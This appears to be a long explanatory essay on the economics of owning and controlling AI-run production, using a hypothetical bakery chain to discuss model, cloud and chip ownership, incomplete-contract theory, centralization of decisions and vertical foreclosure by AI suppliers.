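# Who controls AI-run production: ownership of AI systems and the terms of their use as a source of economic power

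## What it means to own and control production run by AI

In AI-run production, a business produces goods or services with AI systems, not people, making most of the operating decisions, such as how much to order, what to charge, who works on Saturday and how to answer a complaint. Such a business seldom owns the AI system it depends on. It rents the system from another company, which may in turn rent its chips and buildings from others. Economists, lawyers and regulators therefore ask how far the owners of models, chips and data centers can decide who produces, on what terms, and who can monitor the production.

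A hypothetical bakery chain with forty shops rents an AI agent (a model connected to software tools that let it carry out tasks as well as answer questions) from a software company. The agent orders the flour, sets the prices, draws up the staff rosters and writes to customers. In November 2026 the payments company Square released a similar agent for restaurants. According to Fast Casual's *Square's AI takes on menu, labor, marketing tasks for restaurant operators* (2026), it finds cheaper staffing schedules, changes menu prices in bulk and, in a trial feature, prepares orders for items that run low. The restaurant's own people still make the final decisions, so Square's product stops short of AI-run production.

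*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that went further. The safety startup Andon Labs gave an agent built on Google's Gemini model a budget of $21,000 and let it hire staff, open accounts with wholesalers and order the bread. It ordered too much on some days and too late on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In roughly its first month, the café sold $5,700 of goods and spent over $16,000. Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained most of the gap.

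### One flour order, layer by layer

On a Thursday evening the bakery's agent works out how many rye loaves the shop by the station should bake on Saturday, and orders flour to match. The top layer of this decision is the application, which the software company owns. It gathers the till records, the stock count and the weather forecast, adds the bakery's standing instructions, such as never running out of rye before noon, and later places the order with the mill.

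For the judgment in the middle, the application sends a request to a model through an API, which connects a customer's software to a model on someone else's machines. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes the API as the gateway for developers who build their own tools on a model. If the model is Claude, its developer is Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to describe its suppliers in unusual detail. Claude, like any such model, consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Anthropic keeps its copy to itself and decides who may use the model, which makes it the model owner. Running a finished model to get work out of it is called inference, and the flour order requires very little of it.

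Inference takes compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which analysts often measure in H100-equivalents (one is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Anthropic owns little of the compute it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion. The model therefore depends on a cloud layer, made up of companies that rent out processing capacity. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds a fourth supplier, Elon Musk's SpaceX, and describes the software Anthropic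 uses to route work to the suppliers' chips, so any of the four could process the bakery's request.

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX owns both the building, with its power and cooling, and the chips inside, and rents them out as a cloud service. Elsewhere the building and the chips have different owners. When xAI, Musk's AI company, needed newer Nvidia chips, a fund run by Valor Equity Partners bought them and leased them to an xAI subsidiary in a $5.4 billion transaction. tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* lists Nvidia among the fund's investors. The company that operates a data center may thus lease its chips from a fund that the chip designer has invested in.

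The software company could also use an open-weight model, whose weights others can download and run, usually under a license. The software company or the bakery itself would then need no model owner's API, though it would still need chips, its own or somebody else's. Inference demands less of those chips than training does because, as Tom's Hardware explains, it does not require the same tight synchronization between them. Whether open weights free anyone from the large companies is open to dispute. The think tank Common Wealth argues in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* that a company such as Meta gains from releasing a model, because outside developers improve the code for free and build their products around Meta's software. Meta may well benefit in this way, but a bakery with its own copy of the weights can keep operating whatever Meta decides next.

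### Shares, weights and daily decisions

People who say that a company "owns" an AI system may mean that it holds shares in the developer, holds the rights to the model, or can decide what the model does today. Different people or companies can have the shares, the rights and the control.

Anthropic's shares show how far the right to profits can be separated from control. According to final prospectus figures in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the company's stock and Google 13.4 percent. Their shares carry a full claim on profits but no vote, except on a few matters reserved by law. The seven founders hold a single special share that, under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Even the founders cannot choose the whole board, because a trust whose members have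 no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. Such splits are common in technology companies. Common Wealth found that Google's founders held 51.5 percent of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, at the end of 2023, through a class that made up 6.99 percent of the shares.

The rights to an AI model belong to the company, not to its shareholders. A 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic does not by itself entitle Google to a copy of Claude's weights or a say in which businesses may use them. There is some question about what the company's rights cover. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, points out that nobody can own AI in the broad sense, because it is a set of mathematical methods. But on Furendal's reading of current law, OpenAI could arguably treat a particular model, GPT-4, as its property and license it as it saw fit.

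Decisions about what the model does today are spread even more widely. Furendal notes that in large listed companies managers, and arguably not shareholders, hold the real control. Anthropic's staff decide which version of Claude answers and how many requests a customer may send. The software company writes the standing instructions and could move the agent to a different model. The bakery's manager can cap the budget or cancel the order. A company at one layer may be able to stop production without being able to direct it. SpaceX, at the bottom layer, could stop the flour order by switching off the machines, but it has no ordinary means of making the agent buy from a particular mill.

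SpaceX's power to stop Claude by withdrawing computing capacity is hard to determine, because the answer depends on which statement or contract is used. Musk wrote on social media that his company reserved the "right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The condition did not appear in the press release, and *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* (Hajdari, 2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract. Under the spring agreements, described in a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. By October the terms had changed. Anthropic's filing put the price at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with no notice possible before January 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

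### The decisions a contract leaves open

No contract covers everything, so somebody must decide what to do about the things it omits. The economist Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on that fact, first with Sanford Grossman and later with John Moore, and described it in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017). Hart calls the right to make these decisions the residual control right. He holds that owning an asset means having this right, so the owner decides how the asset is used wherever the contract does not.

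His example is a power plant built next to a coal mine, whose owner signs a long-term contract with the mine that fixes quantity, quality and price. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn. The mine's owner has the right to supply high-ash coal and can demand a high price for low-ash coal, because bringing coal from another mine would be expensive for the plant. Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who anticipates it can buy the mine, or can build the plant at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport.

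The bakery is like the plant if its software company has spent a year fitting the agent's instructions to one version of the model. If the model owner then retires that version, the replacement may order too much rye, and the contract guarantees only that the service will be available, not that it will order the right amounts. The model owner decides whether to keep the old version running and what to charge for it. The bakery's position depends on its switching cost, which is the money, time and lost quality involved in changing supplier. A bakery cannot buy the model owner. It can come closest to buying the mine by downloading an open-weight model, or to building between several mines by using an application that can run on two rival models.

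Anthropic uses several suppliers, and Forlini reports that the company's routing software reduces its dependence on any one of them. Anthropic says the software took "years of significant investment", which few small businesses, such as bakeries, could afford.

Hart attaches two warnings to the theory. One drawback of buying the mine is that its manager, now an employee, needs permission to try a new idea and has less reason to think of one. Buying it also achieves little if the manager is indispensable, because the manager can hold up the new owner just as before. Similarly, a bakery that owned a copy of some weights but depended on a single engineer to run them could be held up by the engineer. The theory has also lost some standing among economists. VoxEU attributes Hart's own move away from it to a critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued, roughly, that parties who can foresee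 their possible gains and losses can write contracts that work around events they cannot describe. Their critique bears on whether residual control explains why firms merge or stay apart, but it leaves open the practical question of who decides about the rye.

### Four levers, and what counts as power

The bakery and its software company are both downstream firms, meaning that they build a product or run their operations on a model that another company supplies. An owner further up the supply chain may have four ways to influence them.

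One thing the owner of an AI system controls is access. The owner can admit customers, refuse them, ration their use or cut them off. It may ration use because of a shortage rather than a dispute with a customer. Before the SpaceX deal, a shortage of chips left Anthropic without enough compute, so it had to ration access to Claude, which limited what customers could get done. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled several usage limits for its coding tool and raised the limits on its API.

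Price and quality give an owner a second means of control. It can charge more, or provide slower answers or an older version at the same price. This matters most when the owner also competes with its customer. If the model owner launched its own software for bakeries, it might gain by giving rival software worse service. Economists call this foreclosure, which means weakening rivals by denying them an input they need or making that input worse.

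The terms of use are the contract and policies that set out who may use a model, for what, and when access can end. Common Wealth compares this kind of influence to franchising, where the franchisor owns none of the shops but sets their methods and prices and takes a share of their revenue. A clause barring automated food pricing would change how all forty shops in the chain operate, even though the model owner holds no shares in it.

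The last lever is access to usage data, the records of what customers send to a model, what comes back, and when. The bakery's requests contain its hourly sales, its margins and its planned prices for next month. Anthropic has the same worry about its own suppliers. It warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which provide its computing power and are also its investors, customers and competitors, might "gain insight" into its business and put their own need for computing power first.

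Economic power is the ability to change what others can produce or earn. A company has this power only to the extent that others cannot easily stop dealing with it, so power is different from size. Anthropic is large, with revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts its years of obligations to suppliers with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Google, one of the largest owners of data centers in the world, agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Fortune (2026) calculated that this contract and Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, on the May terms, could bring SpaceX about $26 billion a year, more than its entire revenue the year before. Losing both customers at once could therefore seriously harm SpaceX.

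Market share alone is therefore weak evidence of power. Common Wealth infers from the three largest clouds' 65 percent market share, a 2023 figure, that start-ups on those clouds have "no way out". But market share measures size, and showing that start-ups can't leave would require knowing what it costs them to move. Small firms can also hold a good deal of power. The bakery's software company may have a few dozen employees, but if it alone holds the chain's recipes, rosters and order history in usable form, it can probably raise its price further than Anthropic can.

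### Kinds of evidence

Most of what companies publish describes what an owner could do, not what owners have done. Risk warnings in a prospectus list possibilities, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and Anthropic's remark that its suppliers might favor themselves does not show that any of them did. Zinner makes the same point about the financing contracts behind Anthropic's chips. The contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but this does not prove that a supplier has ever used those rights to apply pressure. Other kinds of evidence tell us more about what owners actually do, but each is incomplete.

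| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Under which conditions ownership would bring power, and why | Whether a real market meets those conditions |
| Estimates of ownership | Who holds the chips and models, and who receives the money | Whether the holders use their position |
| Field records of machines, farms and shops | Who took which decisions day by day | How typical the site is |
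| Contract texts | What an owner may do | How often the owner does it, or what a court would uphold |
| Disclosures about usage data | What owners say they collect and keep | Uses that they leave out |
| Cases of lost access | That an owner pulled a lever, and what followed | How common such cases are, since many customers stay silent |
| Experiments and audits | Whether a system's output favors its owner in a controlled test | Whether anyone intended it, or whether other versions behave alike |
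| Market data and surveys | How prices move and how often customers change supplier | Whether customers stay from contentment or because they are stuck |
| Official investigations | Internal documents and conduct that companies would not publish | Anything outside the suspicion under investigation |

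## Economic theory: why AI may move decisions to a central owner

Economists have long had a reason to expect that production decisions will stay with many people rather than move to one central office. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by filling half-empty steamers, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. A central planner could receive such knowledge only as statistics, which lump together goods that differ in place and quality, although a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

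Hayek thought prices made up for how little the person on the spot knows about the rest of the economy. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know which mine closed. His opponents, including the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, wanted a planning board to set prices and production targets. The argument about local knowledge also applies inside a company. The manager of the bakery chain's station shop may know that a school party comes through on Friday, and a head office that doesn't know this will order too little flour.

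If an AI system can collect and use what the shop manager knows, there is less reason to leave decisions to her. How much less depends partly on how ownership affects people's effort.

### Ownership and effort

When one party buys the residual control right over an asset, another party loses it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, therefore argued that one firm should buy another only if gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's management more than losing control lowers the productivity of the acquired firm's management. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, defined ownership solely as the power to keep others from using an asset, and showed how ownership affects people who own nothing.

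In their example, a luxury yacht has a chef, a skipper and a rich guest. The chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost to himself of 100, which would make the cruise worth 240 to this guest and nothing to anybody else. No contract fixes his reward in advance, so the parties bargain after he has learned it. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the guest. A three-way split would give him only 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the guest owns the yacht, the chef can do without this skipper, because others are easy to hire. He splits the 240 with the guest and gets 120, so he learns the cuisine.

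For more complicated cases, Hart and Moore divide the money by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The rule supposes that the parties arrive one at a time in random order, and that each is paid whatever their arrival adds to what the group can earn. A party's Shapley value is their average payment over all possible orders. On the skipper's yacht, the group earns nothing until all three are aboard, so the last to arrive adds the whole 240. Each party is last in a third of the orders, so each again gets 80.

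### Two managers and a headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies this theory to AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with a shop. The three first agree on who will own the shops. Each then makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as a manager's effort to learn her neighborhood's tastes. Finally, they produce and divide the proceeds by Shapley value. The two managers cannot work together without the headquarters.

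Which owner is better depends on two numbers. The gain from coordination, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when the headquarters directs both shops together, so a λ of 1 means no gain. Local autonomy, α, is the value of her effort when she runs her shop alone, as a fraction of its value when she runs it with the headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that an extra week spent learning local tastes would add $600 to what one manager and the headquarters can earn from her shop, and that α is 0.2, so that the same week would add $120 if she were on her own. The three parties can arrive in six orders:

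- In three of them the manager arrives before the headquarters, so she adds only what she can earn alone.
- In one she joins the headquarters before the other manager has come.
- In two she comes last and completes the group. The complete group has both shops whoever owns them, so this part of her reward is the same either way and drops out of the comparison.

If the manager owns her shop, the extra week earns her half of $120 plus a sixth of $600, or $160. If the headquarters owns both shops, she can earn nothing alone because she has no oven. But when she works with the headquarters, it can now coordinate two shops, and her share is a sixth of $600 times λ, or $100 times λ. Central ownership gives her more reason to make the effort if λ is above 1.6.

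In general, a manager's incentive is stronger under central ownership when λ/6 exceeds 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition, λ > 1 + 3α. The threshold is 2.5 when α is 0.5, and any gain from coordination is enough when α is zero. The headquarters always invests at least as much when it owns the shops. Since people who must share the returns on their effort tend to put in too little, strengthening the managers' incentives without weakening the headquarters' increases the total value. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also be better below the threshold if the headquarters' investment matters much more than the managers'.

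The 3 in the formula is the ratio of two Shapley weights, a half and a sixth. Economists have no perfect model of bargaining, according to VoxEU's account of Hart's work, and a different rule for splitting the money would give a different number. Hart and Moore report that their main ideas hold under several such rules. The threshold of 1.6 is therefore best read as an illustration of the direction of α's effect, not as a prediction for real bakeries.

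### Knowledge that cannot leave the shop

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig bring in Hayek's argument by giving each shop a second asset besides its ovens and counters. This asset is the local knowledge without which the ovens are useless. They first assume that only the manager can have it.

This reverses the result. When a headquarters that owns both shops bargains with one manager, it has the second shop's ovens but not the knowledge to use them. It has nothing to coordinate, so λ no longer affects the comparison. The manager now earns $100 from her extra week under central ownership and $160 if she owns the shop, while the headquarters' incentives are the same in both cases. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gains from coordination might have been.

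AI could reverse it again by turning the manager's knowledge into something a headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways: AI makes written records easier to search, uses recordings of people at work to learn skills they have never put into words, and finds patterns that no person could list, such as signs of card fraud. Once the station shop's habits are in a database or a model's weights, the headquarters can own them along with the ovens, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies as before.

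| What one extra week of effort earns the manager (α = 0.2, λ = 2) | Manager owns the shop | Headquarters owns both shops |
|---|---|---|
| Only the manager can hold the local knowledge | $160 | $100 |
| The headquarters can hold it too | $160 | $200 |

Codified knowledge makes central ownership workable, but doesn't by itself make it better. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) showed a simpler model, with one entrepreneur and no λ, in workshop slides under the same title. In that model, once knowledge can move, the better owner is whichever party's investments are worth more. In the full model, the case for central ownership comes from coordination. If a chain's forty shops have little to coordinate, this condition gives no reason for central ownership, even if the head office knows everything its managers know.

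The knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise only because things change. Last year's record of who buys rye will be of limited use after the school moves, so somebody has to keep learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a related danger, in which AI advice becomes so accurate that people stop making the effort to learn and the general knowledge they shared eventually disappears. Their model concerns general rather than local knowledge, but a shop manager who only carries out orders has a similar reason to stop paying attention. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods.

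### How many shops a headquarters can follow

A head office may have every shop's records and still be unable to use them, because people can only think through so much at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can process K of their shops. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

The ratio N/K appears because only K managers benefit from coordination under central ownership, whereas all N managers can fall back on their shops if they own them. With ten shops and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 6.2 when the headquarters can follow two shops, 2.5 when it can follow five, and 1.2 when it can follow all ten. According to the paper, AI raises K because models can take in hundreds of pages or more at a time and search very large stores of data, both faster and more cheaply than before.

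These figures are rougher than the ones for two shops. The formula gives a manager nothing for working with a headquarters that owns her shop but can't process it, which biases the result against central ownership when K is small. It also biases the result toward central ownership by treating every incomplete group as if it had one manager in it. With ten managers, the Shapley value gives a true pair of one manager and the headquarters a weight of 1/110, while the formula gives it 9/22. Most incomplete groups contain several managers, and a headquarters could coordinate their shops even if the managers owned them. A larger K still favors central ownership, but it matters little whether the threshold is 1.2 or much higher.

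### The evidence from chain stores

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the theory to predict that firms will grow larger, industries will become more concentrated, and local managers will have less say. One of their examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s developed a system, controlled from headquarters, that told each store when to mix dough, when to bake, which cookies to promote, whether to call in extra staff, and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, a co-founder. From 1987 Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide which items each store would stock and how much of each.

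Consistent with this, sales have become more concentrated in large firms. The four largest US retailers had less than 15 percent of the sector's sales in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Outside retail, the share of an industry's four largest firms has risen less, by about 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang found in 2023 that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff, and James Bessen found that large investments in software predict later gains in market share.

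Nearly all of this evidence predates modern AI and concerns tills, satellites and databases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do, and the only AI shopkeeper they cite, Anthropic's Project Vend, failed to make a profit. Concentration is also a poor measure of whether decisions have moved to a central owner, since a large chain can let its store managers decide, and chains may have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper purchasing. Only the two company histories bear directly on managers' autonomy. In both, the retailer ran the system for its own stores, and neither history shows the maker of the computers gaining any control over the retailer's business.

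### Could AI strengthen the shop instead?

The chapter appeared with a comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, in which Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that AI could just as well move decisions outward. Goldfarb points out that in a franchise, much of the knowledge that is hard to write down is at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while the shop's routines are already in the franchise manual. AI might therefore give the franchisee the skills of the head office. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does, and might no longer need the franchise.

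In the model, Goldfarb's franchisee has a higher α. If AI raises it from 0.2 to 0.5, the model favors central ownership only when coordination multiplies the value of her effort by more than 2.5, up from 1.6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but expect central ownership to prevail wherever shops depend heavily on one another. Nobody in this exchange has measured α or λ for an actual business, so the theory alone can't settle the disagreement.

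Goldfarb also doubts that coordination requires central ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, a company whose software runs online shops, supply logistics, payments and analysis to millions of small sellers who make their own business decisions. This is a good objection to the model, in which only a common owner can coordinate the shops when the headquarters deals with a single manager. It eases concerns about power less, because a seller who makes all the decisions about her shop may still depend on the platform's terms, and the platform may compete with her by selling the same goods.

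Similarly, Goldfarb's point that AI is spreading fast doesn't show who will control it. By late 2024, 40 percent of US adults under 65 had used generative AI, but a service can be widely used even if everyone rents it from a single company. Control depends more on competition. Goldfarb argues that developers' power will stay limited if several models keep competing, and open models would add to the pressure.

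Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reasons why decisions might stay local. People still read faces and fold laundry better than machines do, and they cope better with rare cases where there is little data. The reply in the workshop slides is that this "fights the premise" of a discussion about transformative AI. That is fair, but the case for centralization then holds only as far as the premise does. Distance would limit central control even if machines made all the decisions. A signal takes roughly 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. AI agents would also meet situations that their contracts didn't cover, just as people do, so some of them might need control rights of their own.

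The paper counters this with studies from 2025 in which a single AI agent did as well as a team of agents or better. Those results seem irrelevant, since one owner can have a hundred agents. The paper's other reasons are legal and social. Merger control, licensing and data protection can all stop a central owner from forming, and people may simply want a human judge or pilot.

### Who gains

Central ownership makes the total larger when λ > 1 + 3α, but this condition doesn't determine who gets the difference. Hart and Moore assume that the parties can agree on side payments at the start, so that everyone gains from moving to the better arrangement. They don't specify how large those payments are. Hart notes that this bargaining works smoothly only if nobody is short of money. For example, a manager who would be the better owner of the station shop may lack the savings to buy it.

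*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) models a case in which one party loses when the other gains its information. A wholesaler and a retailer each put in effort, and their joint revenue is the square root of the product of their efforts. At first each controls information the other needs, so they split the revenue equally and both put in less than the efficient effort. After the cost of their effort, the surplus is 3/16, or 3/32 each. Sensors and predictive software then give the wholesaler everything the retailer knew, so the wholesaler can hire the retailer for the efficient amount of work and pay only enough to cover the cost of his effort. The total surplus rises by a third, to 1/4. The wholesaler gets all of it, while the retailer works twice as hard as before for the same pay.

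That outcome depends on the wholesaler getting the retailer's information for free. She gains 5/32 from the change and he loses 3/32, so if he had the legal right to sell the information, a price between those amounts would leave both better off. Brynjolfsson and Benzell consider such property rights as a remedy, but note that when many people's data are near substitutes, none of them can charge much alone. The manager of one shop out of forty is in that position, unless all forty managers bargain together.

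### From a headquarters to a model owner

The arguments so far concern a company and its own branches. The bakery's head office might use AI to take decisions away from its shop managers while the model owner that supplies the AI gains only its fee. The model owner doesn't own the ovens, so the theory applies to it only if it controls some other asset that its customers' investments depend on and that they can't easily replace. The knowledge argument applies only if what the shop managers know reaches the model owner as well as the chain's head office.

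Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, take part of this step by considering companies that sell specialized AI products for fields such as law or accounting, and that increasingly reach their customers through a general-purpose agent owned by someone else. Even under a negotiated contract, the agent's owner controls which tools the agent picks first, how it ranks them and what the customer sees, so the owner can make the relationship worth less without changing the agreed price. A company that foresees this will invest less in fitting its product to that agent, as the power plant did when it kept its distance from the mine. Hydari and Muzaffar advise these companies to keep what holds its value with any agent, such as audit trails, professional sign-off and direct relationships with customers.

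Hydari and Muzaffar's argument is verbal, without data, and they limit its scope. They turn to theories of platform competition instead for the many specialists that connect through open technical standards and have no negotiated contract with the agent's owner. On the movement of knowledge, they report that the business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude customers' data from training by default, though an agent's owner can still see which tools its customers use and where the work fails.

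The model also treats the headquarters as one person. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objected that Hart and Moore's theory, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The objection matters for a company like Anthropic, where different people receive the profits, hold the votes and make the daily decisions, so it isn't obvious whose incentives the theory describes.

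Ownership may also matter less than who has the information. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) cites a 1997 distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and the practical ability to shape the decision. The bakery's managers keep formal authority over the flour order. But if they approve whatever the agent proposes because nobody has time to check, whoever sets the agent's instructions has real authority. That may be the software company rather than the model's owner.

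The AI company can also be the weaker party. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply the same kind of model, again with Shapley bargaining, to a user, the provider of an AI agent and a platform where the user has an account. They ask who should decide whether the agent may operate the account. If the platform decides, it can block the agent after the user and the provider have invested in making it work, so both invest too little. If the user decides, some of the harm from fraud, overload and lost privacy falls on other people. Zhang and Xu favor protected access for agents that meet a certified standard, and support this with simulations they call illustrative. In the bakery's case, the platform could be the mill's ordering website. If the mill refuses orders placed by software, someone at the bakery has to type them in, no matter who owns the model.

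## Economic theory: when an AI supplier gains by holding back its customers

Suppose the model owner that supplies the bakery's software company launches its own bakery software and so competes with its customer. The model owner collects, say, $15 a month in API fees for each bakery the software company serves, and earns $50 a month on each bakery that uses its own product. If it slows down the software company's requests and ten bakeries leave, it loses $150 a month in fees. It comes out ahead if four of those bakeries switch to its product, which brings in $200, but not if only two do, which brings in $100. The software company might also move its other ninety bakeries to a different model, which would cost the model owner another $1,350 a month.

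Economists studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in telephone networks. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) applies it to AI. They worry less about who can train a model than about what happens when other companies run their products on it, because the supplier can handicap those products through slow service or hidden choices among tools without changing its prices.

### Why price might be enough

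*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) sets out the classic objection that Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others of the Chicago School raised to theories of foreclosure in the 1970s. They argued that only one product reaches the final buyer, so there is only one monopoly profit, and the owner of an essential input can collect all of it through the input's price.

For example, suppose bakeries will pay $100 a month for ordering software that only one model can run. A software company spends $30 a month per bakery, not counting access to the model. The model owner's own team knows less about bakeries and would spend $40. If the owner shut the company out and served the bakeries itself, it would make $60 per bakery. It makes more by selling access to the more efficient company, which it can charge nearly $70.

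This argument is about sabotage and does not limit the owner's power over price. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an AI monopolist that charges one fee for access and another for each use. The usage fee raises the costs of every firm that buys the AI, while the access fee keeps some firms from entering. If a government caps one fee, the monopolist takes its profit through the other. An owner can therefore affect how many customers it has even if it treats all of them well.

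A supplier with no product of its own also has some reason to want strong customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a provider that sells inference and fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) to two competing firms. The provider always gains when the firms compete harder on quality, but it sometimes loses when they compete harder on price.

### Where the objection fails

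*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) is the best-known reply to the Chicago School. It starts from the difficulty of keeping a promise. Suppose the monthly price of bakery software, in dollars, is 120 minus the number of bakeries served, and there are no costs. A monopolist would serve 60 bakeries at $60 each and earn $3,600. A model owner could try to earn the same amount by charging each of two software companies $1,800 for enough capacity to serve 30 bakeries.

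But once the second company has signed, the owner and the first company can gain by secretly agreeing on more capacity. With capacity for 45 bakeries, the first company would take in $2,025, while the second would take in only $1,350 from its 30. A company that expects this won't pay $1,800. In the equilibrium that Rey and Tirole consider most plausible, each company buys capacity for 40 bakeries, the price falls to $40, and the owner earns $3,200. With ten software companies, the owner would earn only about $1,190, because it would be tempted to sell a little more to each of them.

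The model owner can get its $3,600 back by buying one software company and refusing to supply the rest. Bakeries then pay $60 instead of $40. Excluding the other companies restores the owner's original monopoly profit but doesn't add a second one. Rey and Tirole add that a law requiring equal terms for all customers can make matters worse here, because it helps the owner keep its promise not to oversupply the market. For the same reason, their theory fits secret deals over large amounts of capacity better than an API with a public price list.

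An owner that sells from a price list has a different motive for worsening its competitors' service, because it can't raise their price without also raising it for the hospitals and law firms on the same list. Economides (1998), in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*, studies an owner that sells to everyone at one price and competes with a fixed number of its customers. Suppose the owner in the bakery market above has its own product and charges a single rival $30 per bakery. It earns $3,100. If delays and missing features cost the rival another $10 per bakery, the owner earns about $3,244. If they cost the rival another $30, the rival gives up and the owner earns the full $3,600. Economides proves that the owner gains from every such increase under quite general conditions. But an owner that could charge this one rival $60 would have earned $3,600 without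 worsening the service, so the Chicago School's point still holds where prices are flexible enough.

Economides's model assumes that firms choose quantities, and its result holds less firmly when they choose prices. Mandy and Sappington (2007), in *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries*, found that raising a rival's costs is typically profitable in both cases, but that making its product less attractive often isn't when firms compete on price. A likely reason is that a company with a worse product will cut its price, and the supplier then has to cut the price of its own competing product. Most software companies set a price and serve whoever signs up, which suggests that slowing them down may be a poor strategy for an AI supplier. During a chip shortage, however, each company can serve only so many customers, and the market is closer to Economides's model. Mandy (2000),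 in *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg*, had already concluded that theory alone doesn't settle whether sabotage is profitable, and that the answer depends on the figures for the particular industry.

An owner may also give up profit now to strengthen its position later. In *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2019), an incumbent makes both an essential input and a final product. A more efficient maker of the final product wants to enter this year, and a more efficient maker of the input may arrive next year. The incumbent would earn more this year by supplying the first newcomer. But if it refuses, that newcomer may never earn enough to cover its setup costs, which would leave next year's input maker without an independent buyer. The input maker would then have to sell through the incumbent on poor terms, or might not enter at all.

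In AI, the input maker would be a future model developer, and independent software companies would be its natural first customers. Fumagalli and Motta find that a newcomer that plans to make both the input and the final product is harder to keep out. They also recount an older argument that applies when there are already several suppliers. If one supplier stops selling to companies that compete with its own final product, the other suppliers face less competition and can charge those companies more.

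However, a supplier that favors its own product can benefit the final buyer. In the bakery market, an independent model owner facing a single independent software company would charge it $60 per bakery. The software company would add a markup and charge bakeries $90, and only 30 would buy. A company that owned both the model and the software would charge $60 and sell to 60 bakeries. *What should the encroaching supplier do?* (2026) notes that, for this reason, a supplier that starts selling directly to final customers can improve the performance of the whole supply chain.

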